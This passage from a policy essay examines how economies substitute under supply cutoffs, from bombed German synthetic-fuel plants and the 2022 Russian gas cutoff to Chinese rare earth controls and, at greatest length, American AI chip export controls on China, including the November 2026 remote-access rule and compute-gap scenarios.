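Olson also limited the argument to partial interruptions in rich economies, which have many inessential uses to give up. German oil was the exception. The plants that made fuel from coal produced 316,000 tons a month before the Allies began bombing them in May 1944, and 17,000 tons in September. Workers at Leuna, the largest plant, often had it running again within days, but the bombers came back 22 times and it averaged 9% of capacity. Stocks ran out in about six months. In early 1945, the Germans massed 1,200 tanks against the Russians on the Vistula but had no gasoline to move them.

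Oil plants were also too large and complex to break up and scatter, but the attackers' persistence mattered at least as much. An export control resembles the raids on Leuna only if officials keep closing new ways around it. If they announce it and then neglect it, it is more like the Schweinfurt raids.

### Russian gas

Gas supplied 26.7% of Germany's primary energy in 2021, and 55% of that gas was Russian. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, economists led by Rüdiger Bachmann estimated in early March that a complete stop in Russian supplies would cost Germany between 0.5% and 3% of GDP. The German chancellor replied that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models "that then don't really work," as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023). At the end of March, the head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germans knowingly wanted to destroy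 their entire economy.

The two sides were in effect arguing about σ. Gas cost Germany roughly 1% of its national spending, so the cut-off formula gives these losses of output:

| σ | Gas supply falls by 30% | Gas supply falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 2.3% |

Industry's fears match the first row. The economists' more pessimistic cases assumed a σ of around 0.1 or less. Even that little flexibility makes a 30% shortage bearable, but it would not have done so for a 90% shortage, which is Olson's point about partial interruptions.

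Russia cut off the gas that summer. German GDP still grew in 2022 and shrank by less than 1% in 2023. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), members of Bachmann's group, review the episode in *The Power of Substitution*. Other countries sold Germany much of the missing gas, and German consumption fell by about a fifth. If σ had been zero, output would also have fallen by about a fifth. A mild winter also helped, as did nearly full storage tanks that held about a quarter of a year's consumption.

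The adjustment hurt people more than the GDP figures suggest. German real wages fell by more in 2022 than in any year since 1950, although inflation had other causes too. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that the economists were right but adds that their prediction depended on good policy. The government had to let high prices reach users to give them a reason to use less.

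Moll and colleagues think the lesson applies to a future conflict over Taiwan, since "market economies have a tremendous ability to adapt." That may be too hopeful about chips, because Germany could buy gas from Norway or the United States, whereas a country cut off from TSMC and Nvidia has hardly any other suppliers.

### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets and other products. In September 2010, when China produced about 97% of the world's supply, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near disputed islands. Chinese exporters then stopped shipping rare earths to Japan for about two months.

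In a 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, the political scientist Eugene Gholz concluded that the episode did much less harm than people had feared. Smugglers got around China's export quotas, buyers found ways to use less, and investors were already developing mines in Australia and California. Prices soared and then collapsed.

China tried again in April 2025, during the trade war with the United States, by requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. This time the shortage reached factories within weeks, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago plant for several days in May. In October, China announced much broader controls. After President Trump met President Xi, China suspended them for a year, and Washington suspended one of its own export rules in return.

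Part of the difference is that the 2025 controls covered heavier rare earths, which hardly anybody outside China refines. Buyers had also had 15 years to prepare and mostly had not. Once cheap Chinese supplies came back, the owner of the Californian mine could not compete and went bankrupt in 2015. Japan did better by financing the Australian producer Lynas, though it still bought most of its rare earths from China. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) still rates China as dominant in critical raw materials. Substitution gets easier over time only if somebody keeps paying for the substitute after the emergency has passed.

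### Stocks and time

In all these cases, the outcome depended on whether stocks lasted until substitutes arrived. German bearing makers had enough in stock to last the months it took to disperse their plants. German fuel stocks lasted six months, and the underground plants meant to replace the bombed ones were still unfinished when the war ended. The United States lost 97% of its natural rubber supply in 1942, when Japan overran Southeast Asia, and had no good substitute for the rubber in tires. The shortage hampered its military until new factories could make synthetic rubber on a huge scale, which took about two years.

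AI chips differ from all of these because using a chip does not use it up. A country that loses its gas supply has less energy once its storage is empty, but a country that can't buy more chips can keep using the ones it has for years. It falls behind because the rest of the world keeps buying. If two countries start with the same amount of compute, and one triples its stock each year while the other is embargoed and stays the same, the first will have three times as much after one year and nine times as much after two. A complete embargo would therefore take about two years to put a country as far behind as suddenly losing nine-tenths of its chips would.

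That makes the short-run σ less important for chips than for gas and gives the target time to find substitutes. It also means a control that looks harmless after a year may not be.

### American chip controls, step by step

American controls on chips for China have changed more times than most embargoes, and companies on both sides have adapted to nearly every change.

| Date | What Washington did | What followed |
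|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Banned sales of the fastest AI chips and restricted chipmaking equipment | Nvidia made the H800 for China, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Extended the ban to the H800 | Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory | Chinese companies had already stocked up |
| January 2025 | Tightened checks on who orders advanced chips from foundries | TSMC had made processors that ended up with Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips |
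| April 2025 | Required a license for the H20 | Washington relented in July, and Beijing then discouraged companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | Allowed sales of the H200 to approved customers | By late November 2026, shipments had stopped |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips in data centers abroad | The rule is too new to judge |

The January 2025 step appears in the Federal Register as an amendment to rules that were then six weeks old.

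Allowing H200 sales to China was the largest reversal. The chip has more than six times the raw speed of the H20, and the US government was to receive 25% of the revenue. Defenders of the decision argued that a steady supply of good American chips would deprive Huawei of customers, an economic argument like the one about the Californian mine. But Beijing can protect Huawei's market, and it had already discouraged purchases of the H20. Tao quotes a Chinese analyst who expects that a long halt in H200 shipments will speed up the move to domestic chips.

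### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could legally rent one in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. BIS confirmed this in 2014, before anyone trained large language models on rented chips.

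The new rule took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) says its purpose is to bring controls on remote access into line with those on shipping the hardware. The rule limits remote access by controlling where the chips go. A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers later.

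The rule defines significant compute as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the 30% efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, that many chips would need about ten months to perform the 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. A Chinese developer could therefore run experiments or a modest service below the limit, but not keep up with the frontier from a single site.

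BIS also began requiring a license to ship the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that buyers there would divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the sale. Data centers that already served Chinese customers on a significant scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

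The rule has several gaps:

- It does not stop Chinese companies from building data centers inside the United States and using them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, point out.
- The limit applies to one data center or a linked group. Several unconnected sites could each rent out 700 chips, which would suit experiments and inference better than one large training run.
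- A seller must know about the Chinese customer, so an intermediary that hides its clients may get through.
- Commercial recommender systems, which choose videos or products to show to users, have an exception. Somebody has to check that the chips really do that work.

BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so some of this could change. Morrison Foerster also thinks BIS's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged. The same rule formally repealed most of the January 2025 plan, including its controls on model weights.

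The early reaction was strong. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans. On November 23, the Commerce Department put seven Southeast Asian organizations on the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company it had been investigating for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, reports that officials had stalled Megaspeed's listing for months.

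### Signs that compute binds in China

Growth diagnostics looks for four signs of a binding constraint, and China shows all of them, though not equally clearly.

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that servers with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips sold in China for about 50% more than in the United States. That premium is small for a banned product, which suggests that buyers could get the chips without much trouble. A buyer with no other source would presumably have paid several times the American price.

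There is extensive evidence of evasion. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is enough to run about 1.2 million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips, which use more power. Their public evidence is a mismatch in trade figures, with China recording 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures.

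Those figures include ordinary servers, but the servers that come through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and only AI servers cost that much. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that is about 220,000 chips, less than a fifth of their total. The rest of their estimate depends on earlier years and private sources. They believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest route.

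The third sign, a change in output after a change in supply, is harder to interpret. On Epoch AI's index, the American lead shrank between 2023 and January 2025, after the first controls, and then grew again. Chinese developers could still buy H800s for a year after the first rule, and chips last, so one would expect roughly this much delay in the controls' effect. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A direct test may come in 2027, since Moonshot has said that losing its overseas compute would double the time between its major releases.

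Finally, the developers who do best under a shortage should be those who need the scarce input least. DeepSeek fits this pattern well. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication between chips, which made up for the slow links Nvidia had introduced to satisfy the 2022 rule. American developers also work hard on efficiency, so this sign would be weak without the other three.

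Compute was therefore scarce in China, but American control of the supply had large gaps, and one of the largest was legal until November 2026. The reasons listed in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* include officials' inability to track chips at scale and buyers' use of subsidiaries and intermediaries.

### How large the compute gap could become

Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, has estimated how US policy would affect the gap between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese companies. In its first scenario, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud providers. In the second, Washington enforces its limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. Each scenario has two versions for 2030, because nobody knows how many AI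 chips China will be able to make by then.

The months in brackets come from the formula for turning a compute shortage into time, assuming better methods cut the compute requirement tenfold a year.

| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese chip production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 times (10 months) | 5 times (8 months) | 3 times (6 months) |
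| Strict enforcement | 12 times (13 months) | 17 times (15 months) | 5 times (8 months) |

Strict enforcement would double the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12, but it would put Chinese developers only about three months further behind than the deals would. If the requirement falls only threefold a year, the difference is about six months. These conversions are rough because the American total includes chips that serve customers around the world, and a Chinese company that concentrates its chips on one model may do better than the national gap implies.

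Rhodium Group treats Chinese chip production as independent of American policy, and much of the argument about the controls is over whether that is true. If strict enforcement pushed China into strong production while deals left its production weak, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Enforcement would then give Washington a larger lead around 2027 but no added lead by 2030. If Chinese production grew at the same pace under either policy, enforcement would still widen the gap in 2030, and would widen it a great deal if that production were weak.

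Rhodium Group thinks a muddled mix of the two scenarios is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of Trump's technology advisers will keep Washington from committing to either.

### Two readings of the record

On one reading, the controls slowed Chinese developers and would have slowed them more with better enforcement. CNAS (2025) argued that efficient models such as R1 had not made compute less important and that the gap should widen as the controls took hold. David Feith of the Hudson Institute finds that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which went on sale in 2026, trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Even Xiang Ligang, an industry analyst whom Tao interviewed for Chinese state media, expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to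 persist for some time and calls advanced lithography a remaining bottleneck.

The other reading is that the controls drove China to make its own chips and use them better. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* takes this view, though it concedes that the controls bought time. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reported on research with a similar conclusion. The best-known example is Huawei's August 2023 phone, which used a chip from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Wilse-Samson, in *High Technology Competition*, notes that SMIC made the chip on older lithography machines and that many of the chips were reportedly defective. The phone showed that China could get around the ban on the newest machines, but at a high cost per chip.

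Supporters of this reading also point to China's AI models. Goujon and colleagues rate the United States and its allies as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing but level with China in AI models. That combination would be hard to explain if compute were as tight a constraint as CNAS describes. But smuggling, rented chips and distillation explain at least part of it, and Washington and the American developers restricted all of them only recently.

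The first reading has the better evidence so far. In June 2025, the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. SMIC's total capacity grew by about 10% in the year to September 2026, far more slowly than the world's stock of AI compute, and much of that capacity makes ordinary chips. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it would have pursued self-reliance without them. The controls probably did speed it up by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) lists five assumptions behind American policy that could prove wrong, and the first is that controls will throttle China's own chip production.

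A ban on finished chips sends customers to Huawei, while a ban on chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei's suppliers to serve them. Together, the bans work against Chinese self-reliance only when Washington and its allies enforce the machine ban at least as firmly as the chip ban.

### What to watch through 2028

| Observation | If the controls mainly slow China | If they mainly speed up self-reliance |
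|---|---|---|
| Lag of Chinese models on private tests | Grows from 8 to 10 months to well over a year | Grows in 2027, then shrinks again |
| Models trained entirely on Chinese chips | Few, and far from the frontier | Among the best Chinese models |
| Price of Nvidia chips in China compared with elsewhere | Rises and stays high | Rises, then falls although smuggling has declined |
| Chinese purchases if H200 sales resume | As many as both governments allow | Few, even without pressure from Beijing |
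| Compute gap | On its way to 17 times | On its way to 5 times |

The fourth row may be the most informative because it would show what Chinese companies themselves think of domestic chips. It requires Washington to allow sales again and Beijing not to interfere, which may not happen.

The first row needs the most care, because the crackdown on distillation could also widen the lag. Comparing companies would help separate the two effects. Moonshot depends on rented chips abroad, so the new rule should hurt it most, while a developer with its own chips in China would mainly lose access to the outputs of American models. If both fall behind at the same rate, the crackdown on distillation is the more likely cause.

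These comparisons mean little unless the supply of chips falls. If trade figures still show expensive servers flowing through Southeast Asia in late 2027, a steady lag would be evidence about enforcement, and we still wouldn't know how well China can do without American chips.
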